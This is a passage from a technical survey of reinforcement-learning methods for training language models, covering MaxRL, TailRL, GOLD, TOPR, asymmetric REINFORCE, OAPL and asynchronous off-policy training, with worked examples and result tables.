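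The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem and 1,000 updates. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks, and its pass@k exceeded both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k, and up to 20.5 times as many on further benchmarks.

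That saving depends on a perfect checker to pick out the correct solution from the samples. Without one, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer. By this measure, the larger model scored 72.4% with GRPO and 74.0% with MaxRL on MATH-500, and 23.3% and 26.7% on AIME 2025, a difference of one problem. MaxRL also solved 27 of the 30 AIME problems at least once in 4,096 attempts, compared with 23 for both GRPO and the untrained model. On the three problems that only MaxRL solved, about one attempt in 800 succeeded.

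### Why a different objective helps at pass@1

MaxRL's higher pass@1 is puzzling, because expected-reward training optimises pass@1 directly. MaxRL also beat PKPO, which optimises pass@k directly, at pass@16 on both small tasks. A model trained on the exact quantity being measured should win if training finds the best policy, so the difference must arise during training. One plausible reason is that MaxRL learns from more problems. In all the language-model runs, it produced at least one correct solution for a larger share of the training problems than GRPO did, and only those problems can contribute to further learning.

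Training to maximize √p gives each problem a weight of 1/(2√p), which grows on hard problems at the same rate as GRPO's weight but, unlike GRPO's, doesn't rise again on easy ones. MaxRL still beat this objective by about 20 points at pass@2048 on GSM8K, so GRPO's emphasis on easy problems cannot explain all of MaxRL's advantage.

Part of the gain could also come from larger updates. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, points out that changing the weights changes the size of each step, so when objectives are compared at one learning rate, one may look better only because its steps are larger. Tajwar and colleagues tried eight learning rates on ImageNet, but used the same rate for all methods within each language-model task.

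Zheng generalises the weight to p^(−γ). Setting γ to 0 gives expected reward, and 1 gives likelihood. Values above 1 emphasise hard problems even more but add noise. With γ = 2 and eight samples, a group with one success gets an update 4.5 times as large as a group with eight successes, although it rests on a single correct solution. Zheng finds that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, on how easily each problem's pass rate can change and on the noise, so likelihood is not necessarily optimal. The argument is theoretical, and no one has yet used it to guide a training run.

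### From right and wrong to degrees of success

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, treats every threshold as a separate pass mark and maximises the log-probability of exceeding it, averaged over thresholds. At each threshold, one unit of credit is split equally among the samples above it. Suppose four samples score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The best sample gets all the credit for thresholds above 0.5 and an equal share of the credit for lower ones, which adds up to 65% of the total. Under ordinary reward weighting without a baseline, it would get 45%.

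In the clearest test, Qwen3-1.7B had to speed up C++ programs, and the reward for a correct program was its speedup. The untrained model wrote a correct and faster program only 2.1% of the time, whereas copying the input reliably gave a reward of 1. When trained with GRPO, or with REINFORCE and a leave-one-out baseline, the model learned to copy. Its programs were correct more than 98% of the time, but even the best of 1,024 samples was no faster than the original. With TailRL, the model reached an average reward of 2.92 during training, and its best of 1,024 test samples was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

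Copying was suboptimal even in terms of expected reward, since an average of 2.92 is nearly three times what copying earns. The two other methods had converged to a poor solution to their own objective. TailRL's extra credit for rare successes helped the model get past that solution.

Several members of Ramasubramanian's team also worked on MaxRL, so this is not an independent confirmation. *ANCORA* (2026) uses the MaxRL estimator for self-play, in which a model learns to pose questions as well as answer them.

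### When no sample succeeds

At a pass rate of 0.02, about 72% of groups of 16 samples contain no correct solution. These groups provide no training signal for either GRPO or MaxRL, however much weight the objective gives to hard problems. A 95% chance of at least one correct solution would require 149 samples per problem.

In the ImageNet experiment, MaxRL caught up with likelihood training at a group size of roughly 1,024. At the initial pass rate of 0.1%, 64% of groups that size contain the correct label, while groups of 16 rarely do. Both methods have the same objective, but likelihood training uses the supplied label for every image, while MaxRL learns from an image only when the model samples the correct label.

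Other remedies make the model more likely to solve hard problems, then train on its successes. Researchers have added hints or partial solutions to hard problems, or inserted supervised training on those problems. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reformulates problems that the model cannot solve. With this method, up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

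### Using the likelihood of the answer as the reward

If a reference answer a* is available, the model can learn even when none of its own answers is right. The model samples only its reasoning z, and the reward is the probability it then gives to a*, or the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model gives a* a probability of 0.001 after one line of reasoning and 0.01 after another. Sampled answers will nearly always be wrong in both cases. The probabilities differ by only 0.009, but their logarithms differ by 2.3, which provides a clear training signal.

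Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on models with three billion parameters. The gradient for the logarithmic reward has two parts:

E[log π(a* | x, z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, z)]

The first is REINFORCE applied to the reasoning, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on the answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH benchmark. A low perplexity means the model gives the reference answer a high probability.

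| Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy when sampling | Perplexity of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Supervised, answer without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

Greedy accuracy hardly depends on the training reward. The logarithmic reward gave lower accuracy under sampling, probably because it heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the right answer and so encourages the model to spread probability over more answers. That also explains the low perplexity.

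The last two rows are relevant to the supposed conflict between likelihood and reward. Both methods train the model to make the same reference answers likely, yet their greedy accuracy differs by 38 points. Likelihood alone therefore cannot explain why supervised training did so badly here. The supervised model had to answer immediately, whereas the other could practise reasoning on its own samples.

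The logarithmic reward doesn't require a checker, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues also applied it to written proofs and general instructions, where the reference answers are long. The probability of a long answer is so close to zero that the model learned almost nothing when the plain probability was the reward. With the logarithm, the model matched supervised fine-tuning but nearly stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Longer reasoning was initially associated with a lower probability of the reference answer, so training favoured shorter reasoning. Once there was almost no reasoning left to reinforce, only the supervised part of the gradient still mattered.

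## Learning from a fixed set of scored samples: GOLD and TOPR

GRPO and MaxRL generate new solutions throughout training, and this generation is often the slowest part. Developers could save that time by collecting samples once, scoring them, and training on the same set for as long as it helps. The samples could also come from people or other models. But the plain policy gradient assumes samples from the current model, and every update moves the model further from the one that produced the fixed set.

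### GOLD: reweighting human demonstrations

In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He (2020) applied reinforcement learning to the same human references that likelihood training uses, without sampling from the model. They argued that new samples help only if a reward can identify good outputs that differ from the reference, and that text generation lacked such a reward.

Their method, GOLD, starts from the policy gradient with importance ratios. Multiplying the ratios of all tokens so far made training slow and sensitive to its settings, so Pang and He kept only the current token's ratio. The sampling policy μ here is the people who wrote the references, and nobody knows the probabilities with which they write. Pang and He treated all references in the dataset as equally likely, which turns the denominator of the ratio into a constant that they could drop. The update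 for a reference token wₜ is then

π(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) · Qₜ · ∇log π(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where Qₜ is the reward from that token onwards. Likelihood training uses the same gradient with a weight of 1.

Suppose the model gives one reference token a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.01. Under likelihood training, the gradients with respect to the two tokens' own logits are 0.5 and 0.99. GOLD's weight reduces them to 0.25 and 0.0099. Likelihood training therefore produces the largest gradients for unlikely reference tokens, while GOLD makes their gradients very small. To soften this effect, Pang and He tuned a minimum weight of up to 0.2.

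They tried three rewards:

- 1 for every reference
- the log-probabilities that a likelihood-trained model gives to the next few reference tokens, added up
- the plain probabilities of the same tokens, added up.

With log-probabilities, one very unlikely word makes a reference's total reward very low, whereas with plain probabilities the reference can still score well if its other words are likely. Neither reward would work on the model's own samples, because a model trained to maximize likelihood can also give high probability to bad text.

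The table shows results for writing questions about a passage and summarising news. The last two rows add on-policy training with the test metric as the reward.

| Training | Questions, BLEU | Summaries, ROUGE-2 | Perplexity of the reference questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 14.23 | 17.10 | 29 |
| GOLD, reward of 1 | 14.96 | 17.16 | 111 |
| GOLD, log-probabilities | 15.93 | 17.31 | 149 |
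| GOLD, probabilities | 16.10 | 17.81 | 158 |
| Likelihood, then policy gradient | 14.55 | 17.35 | – |
| GOLD, then policy gradient | 16.38 | 18.14 | – |

The first four rows use the same references, so GOLD's gains cannot come from better samples. On-policy training gained less than GOLD on both tasks, even though it optimised the test metric directly. The GOLD reward that worked best for question generation still added 0.5 to 1.3 points on four tasks with transformers, which were pretrained for every task except German–English translation. Human raters preferred GOLD's question in 38% of 200 comparisons and the likelihood model's in 28.5%.

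Perplexity rises because the trained model gives some references almost no probability. Pang and He accepted this drawback because one good output is usually enough for a summary or a translation. Concentrating probability on fewer outputs also made random sampling less harmful to quality. When they drew each token from the 20 most likely instead of always taking the top one, BLEU on development data fell from 14.13 to 10.08 for the likelihood model, but only from 16.06 to 15.38 for GOLD.

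Raters also found that the likelihood model's questions got worse beyond 14 words, while GOLD's did not. Pang and He attribute this to training on prefixes the model itself would produce. That explanation is doubtful, since GOLD trains only on reference prefixes and its one-token weight does not account for how likely the model was to reach them. A more concentrated model may instead make fewer mistakes that it then has to continue from.

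### Why wrong answers cause a collapse

GOLD never trains on a bad output. Samples from a model include many, and Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, showed why these are dangerous in a fixed set. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Plain REINFORCE on samples from μ then maximises, on average,

Σ μ(y) log π(y | x) over correct y − Σ μ(y) log π(y | x) over wrong y

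The first sum can never exceed zero, because log-probabilities are never positive, but the second can grow without limit. Each tenfold cut in a wrong answer's probability, such as from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.001, adds 2.3 μ(y) to the objective.

On-policy training avoids this because the model rarely samples unlikely answers. Each time a wrong answer appears, training pushes its logit down by 1 − π(y), which is close to 1 for an unlikely answer. If the answer's probability has fallen to 0.001, it appears about once in a thousand on-policy samples, so the average push is about 0.001. In a fixed set where it makes up 20% of the samples, the average push is still about 0.2. In a neural network, the same parameters produce every other answer too, so the endless push from a fixed set eventually ruins correct answers as well.

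### TOPR and the alternatives

The usual remedies change how much each sample counts. In the table, ρ is the importance ratio of the whole answer.

| Method | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 |
| Full importance ratios | ρ | ρ |
| Truncated ratios | ρ, at most 1 | ρ, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | ρ, at most 1 |

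Training only on correct answers is stable, but it makes no use of the wrong answers and keeps the policy close to μ, the policy that generated the samples. Weighting samples by their full importance ratios gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average but has high variance. Truncating the ratios at 1 controls this variance.

Both kinds of ratio, however, slow down learning from correct answers that are unlikely under the current model. If a correct answer is now a hundred times less likely than when it was sampled, its weight is only 0.01, even though this is when relearning it matters most. TOPR (tapered off-policy REINFORCE) therefore gives correct answers the full supervised update and applies the truncated ratio only to wrong ones. For example, it multiplies the update against a wrong answer by 0.01 if that answer has become a hundred times less likely.

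This also bounds the objective. Once ρ is below 1, a wrong answer contributes −μ(y)ρ instead of −μ(y) log ρ, so reducing its probability to zero raises the objective by at most μ(y). Le Roux and colleagues proved that the objective would be unbounded if wrong answers had any minimum weight above zero.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to generate 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and 32 to each of the 7,500 in MATH. They then trained the same model in a single pass over the samples, with no KL penalty, and only the first update was on-policy.

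On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but then its accuracy collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grader needed to find the answer. PPO stalled because most samples soon passed its clipping limits and stopped contributing to the gradient. DPO did better but still scored well below TOPR.

Dropping the wrong answers kept training stable but clearly lowered accuracy. The wrong answers helped mostly by reducing the number of test problems that the model rarely or never solved. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy. Training the 8B model with TOPR to judge solutions to MATH problems raised its judging accuracy from 32.6% to 70.9%, partly because the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

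Full importance ratios unexpectedly did as well as TOPR in the standard setup, because that setup capped the size of each gradient at 1 and only about a third of the answers in its dataset were wrong. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the cap to 100 and the share of wrong answers to 60%, training with full ratios increased the model's share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%. TOPR also did worse under these conditions but still improved on the starting model.

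The case for treating correct and wrong answers differently is narrower, since truncating the ratios for both reached a slightly higher best score than TOPR. TOPR did better when correct answers carried little weight in the data, because training then lowered the probability of nearly every answer, and only TOPR could raise the probability of the correct ones again.

### What a baseline does off-policy

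Subtracting a baseline b splits the average update into two parts:

E[(R − b) ∇log π] = E[R ∇log π] − b E[∇log π], with y drawn from μ

The last average is zero on-policy. Off-policy, it is the likelihood gradient on all the samples, right or wrong. A negative baseline therefore also trains the model to imitate the sampling policy, while a positive one pushes the model away from it.

With rewards of 1 and −1, the baseline also sets the balance between correct and wrong answers. Each correct answer gets the weight 1 − b, and each wrong one −(1 + b). If a share p of the samples is correct, the effective share of correct answers is

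p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b)]

Suppose correct samples have reward 1, incorrect samples have reward −1, and half the samples are correct. With a baseline of 0.8, correct samples get a weight of 0.2 and incorrect ones −1.8, so the effective share of correct samples is 10%. A baseline of −1 gives incorrect samples zero weight and raises the share to 100%. The usual baseline is the mean reward, which is 2p − 1 when a fraction p of the samples is correct, and it always gives a share of 50%.

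To find the best balance of correct and incorrect answers for TOPR, Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 samples, one with 10% correct answers and one with 50%. They then varied the baseline so that the effective share of correct answers ranged from 1% to 100%. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10% to 20% for both datasets and dropped markedly above 50%. The best range was the same on MATH.

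One possible reason is that a low effective share shifts weight towards hard problems, whose samples are mostly wrong. Keeping only correct answers instead favours easy problems, which supply most of those answers.

Changing the mix of samples worked slightly better than changing the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues therefore drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the dataset with randomly chosen wrong ones. They call this Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. The model reached 79.6% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 75.4% with uniform sampling. Both runs drew new samples from the latest model in each of several rounds, so the figures reflect training with occasional fresh samples. On MATH, the rebalancing helped less in the early rounds, when correct solutions were too scarce to discard.

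### Asymmetric REINFORCE: a baseline below the mean

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, left out importance ratios and adjusted only the baseline. They reasoned that a model has little to learn from another model's mistakes if it would probably not make them itself.

They worked out where training ends up if every output has its own logit. Let R̄ be the average reward of the sampling policy. For any baseline below R̄, the policy settles at

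π(y) = max(0, μ(y)(R(y) − b) − τ) / (R̄ − b)

where the constant τ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier three-output example, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and an average reward of 0.5, fixed samples lead to these final policies:

| Baseline | Reference | Equally good alternative | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
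| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a very low baseline, the trained policy mostly imitates the sampling policy, and a baseline of 0 amounts to supervised training on the good outputs. As the baseline approaches the average reward, the trained policy's outputs become less varied, until only one remains.

The surviving output is the one with the largest μ(y)(R(y) − b), so a common, fairly good output can displace a rare, excellent one. In a simulation with 100 options, the best option had a reward of 0.999, but training on samples from one fixed distribution never raised the average reward above about 0.89, whatever the baseline. Arnal and colleagues then repeated the procedure for 40 rounds, each time sampling from the policy that the previous round had produced. Baselines of 0.5 or less produced better final policies than baselines just under the initial average reward of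 0.54. With a baseline at or above that average, the policy was left with one option after the first round and could not recover.

They next trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, taking new samples from the current model every 250 updates. The baseline was the mean reward of eight solutions plus a fixed shift. With no shift, all seven runs of the Llama model collapsed. A shift of −0.1 made training stable, while positive shifts caused earlier collapse. Lower baselines also kept training stable but slowed learning.

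Asymmetric REINFORCE learned faster than GRPO in these runs and ended with higher accuracy, although Arnal and colleagues say the comparison needs further testing. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compares the two methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored higher on MATH-500, with 79.2 to GRPO's 70.2, but lower on all three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions.

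These results seem to contradict the TOPR experiments. For a problem with half its samples correct, a shift of −0.1 gives an effective share of 55%, far above TOPR's best range of 10% to 20%. The importance ratio probably explains the difference. TOPR can give wrong answers a large weight because the ratio shrinks their effect as they become unlikely. Without this ratio, Asymmetric REINFORCE has to keep the total weight of wrong answers below that of correct ones. Neither method works best on old samples with the mean reward as the baseline. TOPR needs a higher baseline, and Asymmetric REINFORCE needs a lower one.

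### When a KL penalty makes old samples safe

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the lowered baseline as plain REINFORCE plus a term for imitating an older policy's responses, the same split as above. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) asked when such an update leaves the best policy unchanged once training has reached it. They proved that the only two ways to ensure this are to use importance ratios for the whole output or to combine a KL penalty with the right baseline, which the group's mean penalised reward provides.

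The second way works because of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. At that policy, the penalised reward R − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every output. In the earlier example, the reference model gave a good answer 20% of the time, and with β = 1 the best policy gave it 40% of the time, or 0.4046 before rounding. The penalised reward is then

- good answer: 1 − log(0.4046 / 0.2) = 0.295
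- bad answer: 0 − log(0.5954 / 0.8) = 0.295

With the penalty, good and bad answers have the same reward at the best policy. Subtracting the mean then gives both an advantage of zero, regardless of where the samples came from, and the updates stop. Without the penalty, their rewards still differ at the best policy, so the updates continue.

Even when the stopping point is right, training may not reach it. Cao and colleagues' proof that it does requires samples that cover whatever any candidate policy might write. With a slightly lower baseline, the data need to cover only the outputs of one good policy, and training does about as well as that policy, because the added imitation discourages outputs the data do not cover. The reduction should shrink as the data grow, to a tenth of its size with a hundred times as many inputs. This theorem supports the idea behind asymmetric REINFORCE, but it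 does not apply to Arnal and colleagues' runs, which had no KL penalty, or to models whose tools return random results.

### Training only on existing data

The advice about wrong answers can reverse depending on how often the samples are refreshed. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with three kinds of reward. On fixed samples, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0, and failed with rewards of 0 and −1 and with rewards centred on the group mean. When they instead drew new samples after every update from a slightly altered copy of the model, centred rewards were the most stable and rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable.

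Marek and Ryabinin argue that positive rewards pull the model towards whatever produced the samples. This is harmless if the source is fixed, because the model can converge to a good imitation of it. But if the source is a faulty copy of the model that is updated along with it, each update adds the copy's error to the model, and the next copy inherits that error.

*Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements from centred rewards on a fixed dataset, even though by that account such rewards should fail there. The samples were Python programs from CodeNet, a collection of programs that people had submitted to programming websites. A correct program received a reward of 1, and a failed one received between −0.1 and −1, depending on the severity of the failure. Each group contained four programs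 for one problem, with at least one right and one wrong. Training used neither importance ratios nor a KL penalty.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on APPS+, a set of programming problems at three difficulty levels. The first three numeric columns are pass@1.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Competition, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 8.2% |
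| Supervised | 9.2% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Policy gradient, leave-one-out baseline | 7.0% | 10.3% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| Policy gradient, GRPO's advantages | 7.7% | 12.1% | 2.7% | 11.5% |
| Exponential of GRPO's advantages | 7.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |

Supervised training worked best on the easiest problems, and training with GRPO's advantages worked best on the hardest. The 88% improvement the paper reports for the competition result is a gain of 1.25 percentage points. On MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks that the model already solved 64.4% of the time, no method helped.

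The results were different for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The ordinary policy gradient methods barely improved it on APPS+, reaching at most 0.6% on interview problems, while supervised training reached 1.9% and the exponential version 2.2%. Taking the exponential makes every weight positive, so this version also trains the model to imitate wrong programs, though less strongly than correct ones. Its better result fits the view that negative weights are harmful on fixed data. But on MBPP, the model did best with GRPO's advantages, which raised its score from 36.2% to 39.4%, while the exponential version lowered it to 35%.

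The runs by Wu and colleagues may have avoided a collapse because they were short. Each used one GPU and batches of eight programs, and took under five hours with the small model and under 30 with the large one. Wu and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters in the larger model, which limits how much training can change it. Plain REINFORCE also looked stable at first in the TOPR experiments, so the runs by Wu and colleagues do not show that training with centred rewards would remain stable for longer.

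## Large-scale training on samples from older model versions

Most large training runs fall between training on a fixed set of samples and generating fresh samples for every update. The model keeps generating new outputs, but it has usually been updated by the time it trains on them. Developers often still call such runs on-policy, because methods such as GRPO come from on-policy theory.

One cause of the mismatch is that developers use each batch of samples for several updates, as with PPO. In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 4,096 answers at a time and made 16 updates from each batch, so at most one update in 16 was on-policy. Many systems also generate the next samples while the model is still training on the previous ones. Differences between the generation and training software make even fresh samples slightly off-policy.

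### Waiting for the longest output

In synchronous training, generation and training take turns. No update can start until the model has finished the longest output in the batch, and reasoning models' outputs vary greatly in length. In asynchronous training, both run continuously. A machine that finishes one output starts another, and the trainer uses whichever outputs are ready.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose one group of machines generates outputs and another trains on them. An output takes 30 seconds on average, the longest in each batch takes 60, and an update takes 20. At time zero, the asynchronous run is already under way and has a full batch waiting.

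| Seconds (invented) | Synchronous generation | Synchronous training | Asynchronous generation | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Batch 1 | Idle | Continuous | Update 1, then idle for 10 seconds |
| 30–60 | Long outputs of batch 1, many machines idle | Idle | Continuous | Update 2, then idle for 10 seconds |
| 60–80 | Idle | Update 1 | Continuous | Update 3 |
| 80–240 | Batches 2 and 3 | Updates 2 and 3 | Continuous | Updates 4 to 8 |

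After four minutes, the synchronous run has completed three updates and the asynchronous run eight.

The drawback is that samples can be stale by the time they are used for training. For example, an output that takes 60 seconds to generate might start at second 25 of the asynchronous run, using the model from update 1. It finishes at second 85 and is used in update 4, which starts from the model that update 3 produced, so the sample is two updates old. Some systems load new parameters in the middle of an output. In that case, the model from update 1 generates for the first 25 seconds, the model from update 2 for the next 30 and the model from update 3 for the last 5, so the average staleness is 1.3 updates.

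Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured an even larger saving on six GPUs. An update took 97.0 seconds in a synchronous run, where all six GPUs switched between generation and training, and 26.2 seconds in an asynchronous run, where four GPUs generated samples and two trained. The hardware was the same, so most of the difference probably comes from time that the synchronous run wasted. For Qwen3-8B, they assigned 12 GPUs to generation and four to training, which gives a rough idea of how much more compute it takes to generate fresh samples than to update the model.

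Huang and colleagues trained a model on long mathematics tasks with tools, using samples at most two updates old. The asynchronous run reached the synchronous run's best accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105. But it needed an additional stabilising method, because training collapsed even at this small lag when they only capped the importance ratios.

### Limits on staleness

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on staleness. Looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates, but a tight limit can force either the generating or the training machines to wait. Li and colleagues describe how two large training systems handle this tradeoff. AReaL, from 2025, limits how far generation can run ahead of training and uses older samples first. DORA, from 2026, allows a fixed range of model versions and moves that range forward only after collecting every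 output from the oldest version.

An output grows stale both while the model is writing it and while it waits for the trainer. If a backlog delayed the 60-second output above until second 150, it would be another two updates out of date. This extra delay has no benefit, because the trainer is already busy.

PACE, Li and colleagues' method, discards finished outputs when too many are waiting. With 150 in the queue and a target of 100, it aims to discard about a third. It starts with the stalest but makes an allowance for long outputs. If the updated model still gives nearly the same probabilities to the early part of an output, the staleness that built up during writing counts for less. Without this allowance, the filter would mostly remove long outputs, which tend to come from hard problems.

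| Training | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics with code execution, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| Asynchronous, discarding the stalest outputs | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.29% | 47.91% |

Filtering fully reversed the drop in scores caused by asynchronous training, and PACE added only two seconds per update in the six-GPU test. Each score comes from a run's best checkpoint, so the 0.22-point lead over synchronous training on the first task is weak evidence of a real difference.

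Developers may also train on samples from an older version to avoid copying the model so often. On-policy training has to send the new parameters to the machines that generate samples after every update, and for large models these transfers can take up most of the running time. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) refreshed the generating copy only once every several updates, though each update still used new samples from that copy. They report that this off-policy GRPO performed as well as the on-policy version or clearly better.

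They also proved a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward. The bound subtracts penalties for the distance between the policies, and one penalty contains the factor (1 − s)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers to a problem are correct, s is 0.5 and the factor is 1. If 2% or 98% are correct, s is 0.14 and the factor is about 6. The same amount of staleness therefore weakens the guarantee more on very hard and very easy problems.

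### Different probabilities from the same parameters

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Generation software arranges its calculations for speed and often uses less precise numbers than training software. For example, in some experiments in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) used 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit numbers for training. Mixture-of-experts models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones.

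One approach is to make the generation and training programs produce matching results. Huang and colleagues list two ways to do this: using a 16-bit format that keeps more digits, and recording which sub-networks are chosen during generation so that training can use the same ones. vLLM is a widely used generation program, and in 2025 its engineers published a version whose results match the training software's to the last bit. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), Ritter, Oertell and colleagues object that such changes slow generation and cannot close the gap that asynchronous training creates.

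Another approach adds a second importance ratio. GRPO's usual ratio compares the current model's probability for a token with the older version's, both computed by the training software. The second ratio compares the training software's probability for the older version with the generation software's. Systems usually limit each ratio separately, and Ye and colleagues point out that this can discard useful updates. Suppose the ratios for a token are 1.3 and 0.8. Their product is 1.04, so the current model gives the token nearly the same probability as the generation software did when it sampled it, yet a limit of 1.2 on the first ratio can block the update.

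Using the product as a single ratio avoids this, but in Ye and colleagues' experiments a few tokens eventually had extreme ratios. They therefore add small random noise to the model's internal representations during training, so that its probabilities depend less on tiny numerical differences. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Treatment of the software mismatch | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
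|---|---|---|
| Ignored (GRPO) | 35.8 | 66.2 |
| Second ratio for each token | 36.4 | 65.3 |
| Single ratio for the whole answer | 34.8 | 64.1 |
| Single ratio for the whole answer, with noise | 36.8 | 67.5 |

On the larger model, both corrections without noise did worse than ignoring the mismatch. But on the smaller model, the reward for GRPO without a correction collapsed late in training.

### Keeping the ratios under control

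Huang and colleagues keep the product of all token ratios, capped at a maximum, and lower the learning rate when this product becomes unreliable. They multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its on-policy value. For example, if the effective sample size is 80% of the batch on-policy and falls to 20%, they halve the learning rate. They also choose the baseline that minimises the variance, which gives most weight to samples with large ratios and large gradients. They report stable training on samples up to 128 updates old, with models of up to seven billion parameters.

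*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* starts from single-token ratios and replaces many of them with 1. It applies the acceptance test from rejection sampling, which draws from one distribution by filtering samples from another. The test accepts each token with probability proportional to its ratio. Accepted tokens follow the current model's distribution, so they get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio.

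The accepted tokens alone are on-policy, but the mixture is not. Suppose the older model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so the test always accepts the first token and accepts the second two thirds of the time. Their total weights are 0.50 and 0.47, a split of 52 to 48 instead of the current model's 60 to 40. The method therefore removes most of the correction in this example. Its reported gains in accuracy and stability may be better evidence for the benefit of weights near 1 than for the value of exact correction.

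### OAPL: a target for each sample

Ritter and colleagues avoid importance weights altogether. Their method, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), treats the older copy that generates the samples as the reference model in a KL penalty. With the sampling policy μ as the reference, the formula for the best policy rearranges, as it did for DPO, to

β log (π*(y | x) / μ(y | x)) = R(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) = β log Z(x)

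DPO needs pairs of outputs to make Z(x) cancel. OAPL estimates it instead, which is possible because Z(x) is the average of exp(R/β) over outputs from μ, and a group of samples from μ is at hand. It then minimises the squared difference between the two sides:

loss = Σ [β log (π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) − (R(x, y) − V)]², summed over the group

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and β is 1. The average of exp(R) is (2 × 2.72 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 1.43, so V is 0.36. The target for log(π/μ) is 0.64 for a correct answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, so correct answers should become 1.9 times as likely as under μ, and wrong ones 0.7 times as likely.

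Just after the copy has been refreshed, π equals μ and the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with V as the baseline. The push on each answer then shrinks as its probability approaches the target. If a wrong answer falls below 0.7 times its old probability, the loss pushes it back up, whereas PPO's clipping can only remove the push. The ratio appears in the loss only as a logarithm, so a ratio of 21,000, which would dominate a batch if used as a weight, becomes about 10.

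The sampling distribution affects how well OAPL learns, but in principle it doesn't change the optimum if V is exact and the samples cover the possible outputs. In practice, Ritter and colleagues use one β to compute V and another in the loss, and tried values of 1 and 5 for the first and 0.01 and 0.001 for the second. When the two values differ, the probabilities implied by the targets no longer sum to one, so the exact theory doesn't apply.

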